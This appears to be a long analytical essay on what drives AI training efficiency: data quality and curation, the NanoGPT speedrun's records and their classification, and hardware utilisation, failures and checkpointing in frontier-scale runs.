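Beren Millidge proposed an experiment similar to Patel and Han's a year earlier, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). He argues that forecasters who divide AI progress into compute and algorithms should treat data as a third source, and that data accounts for much of the progress they credit to algorithms. He warns that he offers no detailed evidence and that his case is "theoretically just vibes", though it draws on his experience in the field.

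Millidge's main example compares two open models, Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's later Qwen3. He says their designs and training methods are nearly identical, and that Qwen3 is far better almost entirely because of its data. He uses "high-quality data" to mean text that matches the tasks developers care about or, more cynically, the tests. Llama 2 learned mostly from random web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 would probably still do better on obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests models on those. Millidge also cites spending on human-labelled data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell it, each had revenue of around $1 billion a year, mostly from large AI developers.

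The Qwen3 example does not isolate data quality because, as Millidge notes, Qwen3's dataset was also larger, and training a network of the same size on more text takes more compute. Patel and Han held compute fixed and still found a larger gain from data improvements than from model improvements. But their comparison begins in 2019, after language models had already switched to Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues consider that switch the largest improvement, so the two results can both be right.

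Anson Ho of Epoch AI thinks that most software progress might come from better data, though he also considers scale-dependent changes important. He considers synthetic data and distillation Millidge's strongest point. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. However, some of the studies Ho reviewed tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress, so he is not fully convinced that synthetic data and distillation can explain the measured progress.

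It is also hard to decide what counts as progress. Penedo and colleagues found that the model trained on their educational selection predicted Wikipedia and academic papers better than the model trained on the full dataset, but predicted ordinary web pages and social media worse. The educational filter could therefore look like a step backwards when measured by loss on general web text, even though it gave a gain of about 8x on MMLU. Such data gains are real for someone who wants a model that answers exam questions, but they cannot be multiplied with gains that other researchers measured by loss.

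Millidge sees signs that algorithms have begun to contribute more, including the Muon optimiser and new forms of attention. He counts reinforcement learning as partly a data improvement, because it began to work only once pretrained models could solve some of the problems on their own.

### How much curation is left

Most of the datasets that Patel and Han compared are selections from Common Crawl, which they describe as a finite stock. The strictest filters already discard about 90% of it. Su and colleagues note that DCLM's 3.8 trillion tokens shrink to about 1 trillion after all near-duplicates are removed, and that returns diminish after a model has been trained on the same text about four times. Recent large training runs use 15 trillion tokens or more.

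Developers have responded by recovering text that earlier pipelines threw away. Su and colleagues found that standard rules deleted 18% of the text that a classifier rated as high-quality, so they stopped applying those rules to high-quality text. Models trained on their full dataset matched those trained on DCLM on MMLU, and the dataset contained about four times as much unique text. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that a common rule that removes garbled pages by requiring mostly alphabetic characters also deletes pages full of mathematical formulas. With looser thresholds and exemptions for technical subjects, they kept 87.3% of documents at this stage instead of 32.6%. After further cleaning and sampling, models with 3 billion parameters trained on their data scored 1.8% higher on average than models trained on leading open datasets.

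This kind of gain has a ceiling, as chip utilisation does. Keeping 87.3% of documents instead of 32.6% gives 2.7 times as many, but keeping all of them would multiply the number by only another 1.15, and many of the added documents would be rubbish. Better selection can still improve the training text, but only up to the quality of the best text in the crawl.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes a similar limit for all data that comes from people. It defines a "human-quality ceiling" as roughly the best material developers can get from experts and things experts have built. Filtering removes text far below this ceiling, and paying bankers or doctors for demonstrations supplies text close to it. To go higher, developers have to create the data, for example by letting a model think at length about each solution or by setting problems whose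 answers a program can check. Forethought expects this to be harder and to slow progress once, but not to end it. It adds that data in many fields is already close to the ceiling, so if progress in those fields has not slowed, the effect is probably small.

Patel and Han did not test whether synthetic text can extend the stock of training text without making models worse. If it can't, they expect the main source of pretraining progress to stall, though they say they have no particular reason to think so.

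## The record history of the NanoGPT speedrun

In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as they can. They all use the same text and eight Nvidia H100 chips, so neither better data nor newer hardware can explain their progress. Training took 45 minutes in May 2024, about 3 minutes in January 2025 and 77 seconds in June 2026. This 35-fold speed-up accumulated over more than 80 successive records, and the model was still a Transformer at the end.

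### The contest and its first 41 records

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote the baseline, a reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters. It reaches a loss of 3.28 on web text from FineWeb, meaning it gives the correct next token a probability of about 3.8% (geometric mean). *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024) contains the contest's rules, code and timings. Contestants may change the network, the optimiser and the code, but not the stream of training tokens. Unless they have changed only the engineering, they must repeat a run enough times to show with 99% confidence that its average loss is at most 3.28. The rules also exclude new tokenisers. In January 2025, when the official record was 2.99 minutes, one run with a better tokeniser took 2.77 minutes.

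The table lists the records up to October 2025. Each speed-up is the previous time divided by the new one. Many records combine several changes, and the last column classifies the main one. The "Kernels" category includes the low-level routines that run on a chip, communication between chips, and software updates.

| Record | Minutes | Speed-up | Main change | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | | Baseline | |
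| 2 | 31.4 | 1.43x | Tuned learning rate, rotary encoding | Schedule |
| 3 | 24.9 | 1.26x | Muon | Optimiser |
| 4 | 22.3 | 1.12x | Improved Muon | Optimiser |
| 5 | 15.2 | 1.47x | New activation function, zero starting values, normalised attention | Architecture |
| 6 | 13.1 | 1.16x | Muon's work divided among the chips | Kernels |
| 7 | 12.0 | 1.09x | PyTorch update | Kernels |
| 8 | 10.8 | 1.11x | Separate input and output vectors for tokens | Architecture |
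| 9 | 8.2 | 1.32x | Shortcuts between layers, limit on output scores | Architecture |
| 10 | 7.8 | 1.05x | 16-bit activations | Precision |
| 11 | 7.2 | 1.08x | More shortcuts, doubled learning rate | Architecture |
| 12 | 5.03 | 1.43x | FlexAttention | Kernels |
| 13 | 4.66 | 1.08x | Attention window that widens during training | Schedule |
| 14 | 4.41 | 1.06x | Extra token vectors inside attention | Architecture |
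| 15 | 3.95 | 1.12x | New pattern for the extra vectors | Architecture |
| 16 | 3.80 | 1.04x | Split extra vectors, sliding attention window | Architecture |
| 17 | 3.57 | 1.06x | Fewer extra vectors, one attention layer removed | Architecture |
| 18 | 3.40 | 1.05x | Tighter limit on output scores | Architecture |
| 19 | 3.142 | 1.08x | 8-bit output layer | Precision |
| 20 | 2.992 | 1.05x | Merged attention weights, long and short windows | Architecture |
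| 21 | 2.933 | 1.02x | Smaller batches | Schedule |
| 21, retimed | 3.014 | | New timing rules and PyTorch version | |
| 22 | 2.990 | 1.008x | Faster exchange of gradients | Kernels |
| 23 | 2.979 | 1.004x | Exchange of gradients during computation | Kernels |
| 24 | 2.966 | 1.004x | Cheaper method of exchange | Kernels |
| 25 | 2.896 | 1.024x | PyTorch update | Kernels |
| 26 | 2.863 | 1.012x | Batches that begin at document boundaries | Data handling |
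| 27 | 2.817 | 1.016x | Faster symmetric matrix multiplication | Kernels |
| 28 | 2.812 | 1.002x | Gate on attention | Architecture |
| 29 | 2.731 | 1.030x | FlashAttention 3 | Kernels |
| 30 | 2.717 | 1.005x | First feed-forward layer removed | Architecture |
| 31 | 2.656 | 1.023x | Position encoding that adapts to the window | Architecture |
| 32 | 2.625 | 1.012x | Better use of several chips | Kernels |
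| 33 | 2.565 | 1.023x | Text loaded in the background | Data handling |
| 34 | 2.547 | 1.007x | Each token mixed with the previous one | Architecture |
| 35 | 2.527 | 1.008x | First attention layer removed | Architecture |
| 36 | 2.495 | 1.013x | Shared exchange of gradients | Kernels |
| 37 | 2.483 | 1.005x | 16-bit loss calculation | Precision |
| 38 | 2.476 | 1.003x | More accurate step inside Muon | Optimiser |
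| 39 | 2.447 | 1.012x | Some parameters updated every other step | Optimiser |
| 40 | 2.358 | 1.038x | Early layers' contribution partly removed before prediction | Architecture |
| 41 | 2.345 | 1.006x | NorMuon, a variant of Muon | Optimiser |

### Forty steps and their sizes

The 40 speed-ups multiply to 19.7x when record 22's speed-up is measured from the retimed figure. The median speed-up is 1.034x, and none reaches 1.5x. The five largest (records 2, 3, 5, 9 and 12) multiply to 5.0x, or 54% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and the other 35 multiply to 3.9x. It takes the twelve largest to exceed 10x.

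Progress slowed sharply after the first months. The median speedup per record was 1.09x in the first half of the table and 1.01x in the second. The speedups then stopped shrinking. They averaged 1.3% over records 22 to 41 and 1.4% over the next 37 records, which brought the time down to 85.56 seconds by March 2026.

In July, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, also used interviews with two prolific contributors to estimate that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, or $2,400. The effort per record appeared stable. If that rate continued, a tenfold speed-up would require about 231 improvements of 1%, which would take some 3,700 hours of work, or $555,000. METR calls its cost estimates highly uncertain and says it would have expected improvements to become more expensive.

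As in OpenAI's AlexNet comparison, the individual speedups multiply to the total by construction, so failed attempts are better evidence of overlap. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how a Yale student and two classmates cut the record by 0.6 seconds in May 2026 after dozens of failed experiments. One failed idea let the model learn how sharply each part of its attention should focus. Within 200 training steps, these settings had returned to almost exactly their old values, because another component already did the same job. The team also added an explicit target for attention when no word was relevant, but the model already used the token at the start of each document for this.

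Grouping the 40 steps by type gives the following totals.

| Type | Records | Combined speed-up | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 16 | 3.6x | 43% |
| Kernels, communication and software updates | 11 | 2.0x | 24% |
| Schedule and settings | 3 | 1.6x | 15% |
| Optimiser | 5 | 1.4x | 12% |
| Numerical precision | 3 | 1.1x | 4% |
| Data handling | 2 | 1.04x | 1% |

These shares depend on how one classifies mixed records. Record 2 combined a better learning rate with rotary encoding. Counting it as architecture would raise architecture's share to 55% and reduce the share of schedules to 3%.

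Few of the ideas were new. METR (2026) used an AI model to help classify the first 77 records by the origin of their main idea. Of the 31x total speed-up, ideas that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, ideas they adapted contributed a factor of 3.0, and their own inventions a factor of 1.6. Only one of the first 20 records came from an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. As with CPLEX 6.5, much of the early speed-up came from ideas that other researchers had already published.

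### Muon, FlexAttention and a small gate

Muon is the contest's best-known invention. The older Adam optimiser scales the update of each parameter separately, while Muon adjusts a whole matrix of parameters at once. It keeps a running average of recent gradients, the matrices that show how to change the parameters to reduce the loss. Any such matrix M can be written as

M = U S Vᵀ

where U and V contain directions and S contains the strength of the update along each. Muon replaces M with U Vᵀ, which gives every direction the same strength. Calculating this exactly would take too long, so Muon scales M until no strength exceeds 1 and then repeats an approximation five times:

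X ← 3.4445 X − 4.7750 (XXᵀ) X + 2.0315 (XXᵀ)² X

Each repetition turns a strength s into 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. Two directions that start with strengths of 0.5 and 0.1 finish at about 0.77 and 0.71, so the fivefold difference almost disappears. The results don't settle at exactly 1, but Jordan and colleagues found that this hardly matters.

By one estimate, a model trained with Muon needs about two-thirds as much text to learn as much as one trained with Adam. The first version sped up training by only 1.26x, partly because every chip repeated the same extra calculations. Improving the method and dividing its work among the chips raised the combined speed-up of records 3, 4 and 6 to 1.63x. According to METR, developers have since used Muon to train the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

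Record 12 depended on other people's engineering. The earlier code split the text into passages of 1,024 tokens and compared each token with all the earlier ones in its passage. FlexAttention, a new tool in the PyTorch library, lets developers choose which tokens the model compares and skips blocks of comparisons they exclude. Braden Koszarsky used it to process about 64,000 tokens as one sequence without comparing every pair, which cut the time from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes. METR describes the contribution as essentially a switch to FlexAttention, although the tool itself is sophisticated.

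The Yale team's improvement shows how contestants turn a slightly lower loss into a shorter run. When attention processes a token, part of its output repeats information from that same token, which the next layer receives anyway through a shortcut. A published method removes this part:

y ← y − g × (y · v) v

where y is the output, v is the token's own value vector scaled to length 1, and g is the strength of the correction. With g fixed at 1, the model narrowly missed the target loss. The team then let each attention head (one of several parallel attention calculations) learn its own g, starting from 0, which added only 36 parameters.

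On the team's machine, the previous record's code took 80.40 seconds for 1,440 scheduled steps. Cutting 30 steps reduced this to 78.76 seconds, but the loss rose to 3.283. With the learned correction, the shorter run reached 3.279 in 79.85 seconds. The correction added back 1.09 of the 1.64 seconds saved, leaving the run 0.7% faster than the previous record's code.

### Time saved and compute saved

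In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Hans Gundlach, the first author of the pretraining study, used AI models to estimate the number of operations behind each record. He attributes nearly all the speed-up to fewer operations and only about 1.1x to everything else, including performing them faster. The project's token counts fit this estimate. *Modded-NanoGPT*, ecosyste.ms' February 2025 copy of the project page, lists 0.73 billion tokens for the record and 10 billion for the baseline. Training time had fallen by a factor of 15 and the token count by a factor of 13.7, so the time per token had fallen by a factor of only 1.1.

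In the table above, however, kernels and precision together contribute about 2.3x. One likely explanation is that they offset slowdowns from other improvements. Record 6 reduced the extra work that Muon added, and the Yale team's correction made each step slower but reduced the number of steps. Without engineering gains, some of the changes that made learning more efficient would have saved less time or none. FlexAttention also changed the length of the training sequences, so some of its 1.43x may not belong under engineering.

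The baseline already used fast attention and compiled code, so there was little left to gain from further engineering. Gundlach estimates that engineering had contributed a little over 2x between OpenAI's training of the largest GPT-2 in 2019 and Karpathy's replication in 2024. He thinks much of this work is valuable mainly because it makes larger models possible, as Patel and Han also argue.

### Where Gundlach's two studies disagree

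Gundlach calls algorithmic progress "dark energy" because its effect grows with model size. In the speedrun, he finds that compute efficiency improved 1.61x a year. The contest began in 2024, but he spreads the gain over 2019 to 2026 because the baseline reproduces a model from 2019. Spreading the 31x speed-up over the contest's first 22 months would give about 6.5x a year, but much of that would be contestants catching up with existing research.

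The pretraining study implies a similar rate, 1.58x a year between 2012 and 2023, for runs of about 10¹⁸ operations. Gundlach himself calls the match suspiciously close. The match is weak confirmation because nearly all of the study's gain at that scale came from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer, and the speedrun began with a Transformer.

For 2019 to 2023, the years covered by both studies, the experiments predict a gain of 2.85x, while the speedrun's annual rate implies 6.77x. On a logarithmic scale, the first gain is only 55% of the second. Gundlach suggests that some speedrun techniques may not work at larger scale, that contestants have tuned their code to the benchmark, and that his experiments probably missed some innovations. The 6.77x figure is also an estimate that assumes progress was equally fast throughout 2019 to 2026, although some important techniques, including Muon,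 appeared only in 2024.

The studies also found very different gains from small improvements. The pretraining study credits its scale-invariant changes with 2.6x, while the speedrun's many small changes reduced compute by about 28x. The pretraining experiments tested only a few changes and stopped at 2023, so the speedrun makes it more plausible that they missed a long tail of useful ones. Gundlach finds no strong scale dependence in the speedrun techniques. Even if those techniques kept their full 28x in larger models, the gain would be far less than the 352x extrapolated for the Transformer.

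Gundlach also estimates what data would add. Karpathy's 2024 version of the smallest GPT-2 matched the original on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, with about a tenth as much training text. Combining this with the speedrun gain gives about 300x, or 2.2x a year. But OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on the same small dataset many times, so Gundlach attributes only 2–4x to better text itself. Patel and Han estimate 12x for 2019 to 2025, though they used different tests. Gundlach warns that the newer text may suit HellaSwag particularly well.

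### One target and small models

The contest favours methods that work in short runs. Djdumpling's team tried several optimisers that gather information slowly, one of them over tens of thousands of steps, and none helped in a run of about 1,500. The team thinks such methods might do better in longer runs. Starting with shorter sequences made individual steps faster, but recompiling the code each time the length changed took more time than the faster steps saved. That fixed delay would matter much less in a run lasting weeks.

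Contestants can also fit their settings closely to the target. With the current recipe, most of the result depends on the last 200 steps, for which they have tuned the learning rate by hand. Jordan and colleagues found that records 23 and 24, and probably 22 and 25, narrowly failed to qualify, with an average loss of 3.281. They kept these records because they attributed the miss to a change they had made when retiming record 21. In the Yale team's tests, removing 30 steps raised the loss by 0.004. A miss of 0.001 would therefore correspond to roughly eight steps, or half a percent of the run, which is about as much as record 23 or 24 gained.

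Differences between machines can be larger than a typical improvement. Djdumpling reports that record 80 took 85.9 seconds on H100s from another provider, while the official record at about that time was around 82 seconds. PyTorch updates also change training times. Records 7 and 25 came from updates and together made training 1.12 times as fast, but another update in May 2025 slowed record 21 from 2.997 to 3.014 minutes. The organisers retime the code after such changes. Otherwise, the effect of a new rule or library version could look like a change in the algorithm.

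Two tests suggest that most of the gains carry over to moderately larger models. One used the contest's second track, which has a 350-million-parameter model and a lower target loss. The baseline took 5.8 hours to reach that target. In January 2025, Jordan scaled up the recipe from the small track and reached it in 29.3 minutes, an 11.9x gain. The small track had improved 15x by then, so the larger model kept about 91% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The second track's record table lists this as a single improvement, although it came from 19 successive records on the small track.

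At 1.5 billion parameters, the October 2024 recipe matched GPT-2's HellaSwag score for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's baseline. This 2.5x saving was roughly 70% as large, on a logarithmic scale, as the 3.4x to 3.8x speed-up that contestants had reached on the small track. The two tests use different targets, so they don't establish that the gains shrink steadily as models grow. Jordan and colleagues expect that some techniques, such as limiting the output scores, won't work in much larger models. Even the small track's original baseline used only about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations, nearly 2,000 times fewer than the 2023 frontier run in the pretraining study.

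### The 600-fold fall in the cost of GPT-2

The 600x fall in cost that Byrnes uses to check his estimates comes from Karpathy's nanochat project. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, training the largest GPT-2 originally cost $43,000, for 168 hours on 32 TPU v3 chips at $8 per chip-hour. In a January 2026 post reproduced by Willison (2026), Karpathy reported beating that model's average score on 22 tests after 3.04 hours of training on eight H100s, for about $73. He says the cost fell 2.5x a year and that many of the latest improvements originated in the NanoGPT speedrun.

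Part of the reduction came from cheaper computing. Gundlach calculates that an H100 rented in 2024 provided about 11 times as much peak speed per dollar as Google's 2019 hardware, which leaves about 54x for software, data and better use of the chips. Byrnes estimates 6x for hardware, which leaves about 100x. Hardware therefore accounts for roughly 28–38% of the reduction on a logarithmic scale, and everything else improved by 1.8–1.9x a year.

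Most of the hardware gain came before the speedrun. Karpathy's 2024 replication cost $672, 64 times less than the original. Better hardware accounts for 11x of that drop, which leaves about 6x for other improvements over those five years. By January 2026, nanochat had reduced the cost another 9x. This is much smaller than the speedrun's gain over nearly the same period, but nanochat uses different training code and a different test, so the comparison doesn't show exactly how many techniques transferred.

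Other estimates of software progress since GPT-2 differ widely. METR cites Whitfill's estimate of a 707x speed-up on fixed hardware and Gundlach's estimate of a 75x cost reduction. GPT-2's original training run is too poorly documented to resolve the disagreement. Estimates of how many passes OpenAI made over the training text range from 10 to 100, and a higher number makes the original method look more inefficient.

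### A second speedrun with larger steps

*Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* (Öztürk, Pfefferle and Hutter, 2026) applies the contest format to models that make predictions from tables of data. Contestants train one such model, nanoTabPFN, on artificial tables until it performs as well as a random forest, an older standard method. Eight steps reduced the training time from 74.32 to 0.92 minutes on one graphics processor, an 81x speed-up.

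The median step was about 1.5x, far larger than in the NanoGPT speedrun. The largest, 5.4x, combined a higher learning rate, a rewritten attention routine, lower numerical precision and changes to the network. The baseline had more room for such gains because it used 32-bit arithmetic throughout and processed one table at a time. The final version needed 22 times fewer training tables and processed each one about 3.7 times as fast, so engineering contributed much more than the 1.1x Gundlach found for NanoGPT.

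Contestants could also copy techniques from language models. Muon made training 1.37 times as fast with almost the same settings as in the NanoGPT speedrun. Averaging the model's recent versions helped set another record, although djdumpling's team had gained nothing from it in NanoGPT. The difference is consistent with the idea that a change helps less when developers have already tuned the rest of the system.

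Öztürk and colleagues also tested whether their fast recipe was useful only for reaching the target. They trained the improved model for 71 minutes, about as long as the baseline had needed. It scored approximately 0.82, on a scale where 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing. The baseline had scored 0.807, close to the random-forest target, so the faster recipe remained better with training well past the target.

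## Utilisation, failures and debugging in large training runs

The NanoGPT speedrun uses eight chips for about a minute, so its contestants lose little time to slow networks or broken machines. Frontier developers train on thousands of chips for weeks, and most of the chips' theoretical capacity goes to waste. The compute that contributes to the finished model is a product:

useful compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation × share of time training × share of work kept

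Utilisation is the share of peak speed that goes into useful work while the run is active. Training time is lost when a machine fails and the whole run stops. Completed work is lost when developers have to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model or abandon a bad run. Gains in utilisation, the share of time spent training and the share of work kept multiply together, but none of the three can exceed 100%.

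### Utilisation since 2019

The standard measure is model FLOPs utilisation:

utilisation = tokens per second × operations per token ÷ (chips × peak speed)

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a 2026 textbook, explains why training a model with N parameters takes about 6N operations per token. Each parameter takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to change the parameters. Attention adds a little more. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which the Chinese company ByteDance trained a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 chips at 1.98 million tokens per second. Each chip had a peak of 312 trillion operations per second, so the 6N rule gives a utilisation of 54%, close to the 55.2% reported in the paper.

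Utilisation was much lower shortly before OpenAI trained GPT-3. In *Megatron-LM* (2019), researchers at the chip maker NVIDIA reached 30% of peak speed on a single chip. On 512 chips, they got 74% of the speed that perfect scaling would have given, or about 22% of peak. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) reported 163 trillion operations per second per chip, or 52% of peak, but this includes calculations that the program repeated to save memory. The paper's estimate of 84 days to train a trillion-parameter model on 450 billion tokens implies about 39% by the formula above. Google's PaLM reached 46% on 6,144 of the company's own chips, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*.

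Meta reports utilisation of 38–43% for Llama 3 in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), including 41% in one configuration on 16,000 chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens for a model that uses 37 billion parameters per token. By the 6N rule, which counts six operations per parameter per token, each chip did about 343 trillion useful operations per second, or 35% of its 16-bit peak. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American company Reflection, reports 21% utilisation during normal running on much newer chips.

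| Run | Chips | 16-bit peak per chip (trillion operations per second) | Utilisation | Useful speed per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM, 2019 | 512 V100 | 130 | 22% | 29 |
| ByteDance's test, 2024 | 12,288 Ampere | 312 | 55% | 172 |
| Llama 3, 2024 | 16,384 H100 | 989 | 41% | 406 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | 2,048 H800 | 989 | 35% | 343 |
| Beam, 2026 | 6,144 GB300 | 2,250 | 21% | 473 |

Useful speed per chip rose 16-fold between the first and last rows, while utilisation ended about where it began, so nearly all of the increase came from faster chips. The last two models use mixture-of-experts designs, which need fewer operations per token but more communication between chips. The extra communication may lower utilisation and offset part of the saving in operations.

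### Keeping thousands of chips busy

A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so developers divide the work in several ways at once. In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes different text. In tensor parallelism, several chips share each large calculation. In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds a few layers and passes its results to the next. All three methods make chips wait for one another.

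In a pipeline, the later chips have nothing to do until the first results reach them, and the earlier ones finish first. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the idle time relative to the computing time as

idle ratio = (P − 1) ÷ (V × M)

where P is the number of chips in the pipeline, M is the number of pieces into which the program cuts each batch of text, and V is the number of separate blocks of layers on each chip. With 8 chips, 32 pieces and one block per chip, the idle time is 22% of the computing time. With six blocks per chip, it is 3.6%, although the chips then have to exchange data more often.

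Engineers hide much of the remaining communication by running it during the arithmetic. This hides all of it only if the arithmetic takes at least as long as the transfer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) combines the two in a single routine for the model's expert layers. Each token sent to an expert requires 6hd operations and 3h bytes of communication, or 2d operations per byte, where h and d are the widths of the layers. A chip that does fewer than 2d operations in the time it takes to transfer one byte can therefore hide the communication completely, and a faster network would bring no further gain.

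Jiang and colleagues measured the effect of eight changes by adding them one after another to the open-source program Megatron-LM, on 256 chips.

| Change | Utilisation afterwards | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 47.7% | |
| Attention runs alongside the next step of each layer | 52.3% | 1.10x |
| Attention limited to nearby tokens | 53.3% | 1.02x |
| Tensor-parallel communication hidden | 55.5% | 1.04x |
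| Pipeline communication hidden | 58.0% | 1.05x |
| Data-parallel communication hidden | 59.5% | 1.03x |
| Faster routines for single steps | 61.2% | 1.03x |
| Better data loading, removal of faulty code | 62.3% | 1.02x |
| Batches three times as large | 65.3% | 1.05x |

Together the changes give 1.37x. As in the speedrun, the steps multiply to the total by construction, but another measurement by Jiang and colleagues allows a test for overlap. The unmodified program reaches 53.0% with the larger batches, a gain of 1.11x from that change alone. The other seven changes give 1.31x without the larger batches. If the two gains were independent, they would multiply to 1.45x, but the measured total is 1.37x, a retained share of 0.84. Larger batches shorten the idle time in the pipeline, and some of the other changes probably remove part of the same idle time.

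The gains also depend on the number of chips. With the batch size held fixed, ByteDance's system was 1.21 times as fast as Megatron-LM on 3,072 chips and 1.34 times as fast on 12,288, because communication takes up a larger share of the time on larger clusters.

Small changes still matter on the newest hardware. Beam's developers found that their routine for RMSNorm, a simple rescaling step, occupied so much of each chip that it delayed communication. Replacing it with another routine for the same formula cut the time per training step by 10%. Google's AI agent AlphaEvolve has also found a faster routine for training Gemini.

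### Failures and restarts

Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, or one every 2.8 hours. It had not planned 419 of them, and it attributed about 78% of these to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The run still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, so the average interruption lost less than 17 minutes. A cluster ten times as large, with the same failure rate per chip, would be interrupted about every 17 minutes, and a training run on it would make little progress unless recovery also became faster. Faster recovery is therefore partly a requirement for larger runs, like the model changes that Patel and Han credit with enabling larger networks.

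To limit the loss from a failure, the training program regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model and everything else it needs to continue. If saving stops the run for s seconds, the program saves every τ seconds, and failures come every M seconds on average, then

share of time lost ≈ s/τ + τ/(2M)

The first term is the time spent saving. The second is the work lost in a failure, which on average is half the interval between saves. The loss is smallest, at √(2s/M), when τ = √(2sM).

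In *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how long training stalls during each save on about 16,000 chips. The stall was 13 seconds with standard software and 0.02 seconds with a system that saves in the background. If the run fails every 10,000 seconds, as Llama 3's did, the smallest possible loss of training time falls from 5.1% to 0.2%. Cutting the stall 650-fold therefore makes the whole run about 1.05 times as fast.

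Restarting a run also takes time. Jiang and colleagues cut the time to set up communication among 2,048 chips from 1,047 seconds to under 5. At the old speed, a hundred restarts would have taken 29 hours, or about 4% of a four-week run. The delay had also slowed routine tests, so shortening it helped research as well as training.

Finding the fault can take longer than restarting. Wan and colleagues classified the incidents in 778,135 training jobs over three months. When a failure produces an error message, engineers usually learn of it within about a minute. In about 10% of incidents, the job hung, and engineers took more than an hour and a half to diagnose one such case by hand. ByteDance's system now replaces a whole group of suspect machines with spares that have already passed their checks. The group is typically eight machines, of which only one or two are faulty. With this system,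 a three-month run on 9,600 chips reached up to 97% productive time.

Google's training system for *Gemini 2.5* (2025) continues on fewer chips after a local failure, so the failure delays training by tens of seconds instead of ten minutes or more. The chips spent 93.4% of the run computing. According to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026), a similar measure was 97% for the first Gemini, which was trained on a smaller system.

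Beam's pretraining shows how much a less settled system can lose. Only 77.0% of the 21.9 days went into steps that the developers kept. This figure, which they call goodput, combines the last two factors of the product. The run recovered from 103 interruptions. A typical recovery took 9.7 minutes to reach the first new step and another 50 minutes to return to 95% of normal speed. Because of these slow restarts, average utilisation was 18% instead of 21%, so failures reduced utilisation as well as goodput.

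For the last fifth of the steps, the developers relaunched the run with accumulated fixes, including different alert thresholds, a new checkpoint interval and better detection of faulty hardware. Goodput rose from 73.2% to 92.3%, a gain of 1.26x. The fixes may account for only part of this gain, because the cluster spent 1.7 days of the run on other work. If all of that time came before the relaunch and lowered the 73.2% figure, the fixes raised goodput by about 1.15x.

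### Ceilings, lower precision and new chips

Suppose a developer trains on H100 chips at 40% utilisation, and the run is active 90% of the time and keeps 95% of its work. The table shows the effect of a modest improvement in every factor.

| Factor | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | 989 | 1,187 | 1.20x |
| Utilisation | 40% | 46% | 1.15x |
| Share of time training | 90% | 95% | 1.06x |
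| Share of work kept | 95% | 98% | 1.03x |
| Useful speed per chip | 338 | 508 | 1.50x |

A 60-day run now takes 40 days, although no single gain exceeds 1.2x. The team can't repeat this for long, because none of the three factors can exceed 100%. Reaching that limit would give 2.5x from utilisation, now at 40%, 1.11x from the share of time spent training, now at 90%, and 1.05x from the share of work kept, now at 95%. Together that is at most 2.9x. The practical limit is lower, because the highest utilisation in the earlier table is ByteDance's 55% on 12,288 chips, and going from 40% to 55% is a gain of only 1.4x.

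The first row of the example is different because the peak itself can rise. Storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 doubles the peak speed of an H100. DeepSeek-V3 used 8-bit arithmetic for most of its heavy calculations, which DeepSeek says sped up training and saved memory. DeepSeek's other claimed savings affect different factors. A pipeline schedule called DualPipe leaves fewer idle gaps and hides most of the communication. Careful use of memory avoided the need for tensor parallelism, which requires a lot of communication. Training also never went badly enough to require returning to an earlier checkpoint. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million chip-hours.

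Eight-bit arithmetic speeds up only part of a training run, because attention and some other sensitive steps stay at higher precision, according to *DeepSeek* (2025), a review of the company's models. If the steps that can use 8 bits take 60% of the time (an assumed figure), doubling their speed makes the whole run 1.43 times as fast by Amdahl's law. The review also reports that the error relative to 16-bit training stayed below 0.25%. For the model with a loss of 2.9 in the first section, a full 0.25% increase in loss would be equivalent to losing about 8% of the compute. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) says DeepSeek tested the method on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters before adopting it.

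Lower precision also changes the peak against which utilisation is measured. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) uses the chip's peak for the precision in use. DeepSeek-V3's 343 trillion operations per second is 35% of the 16-bit peak but only about 17% of the 8-bit one. Against the 8-bit peak, the room for improvement is nearly 6x instead of 3x.

New chips likewise raise the peak speed against which utilisation is measured. Beam's chips have 2.3 times the peak speed of Llama 3's. At Llama 3's useful speed per chip, their utilisation would have been 18%, down from Llama 3's 41%. Beam reached only 21% in normal running, so its developers had turned little of the higher peak into useful work. Over the whole run, including interruptions, each of Beam's chips averaged about 312 trillion useful operations per second, compared with at least 365 trillion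 for Llama 3. Part of the shortfall comes from Beam's mixture-of-experts training, which is harder to run efficiently.

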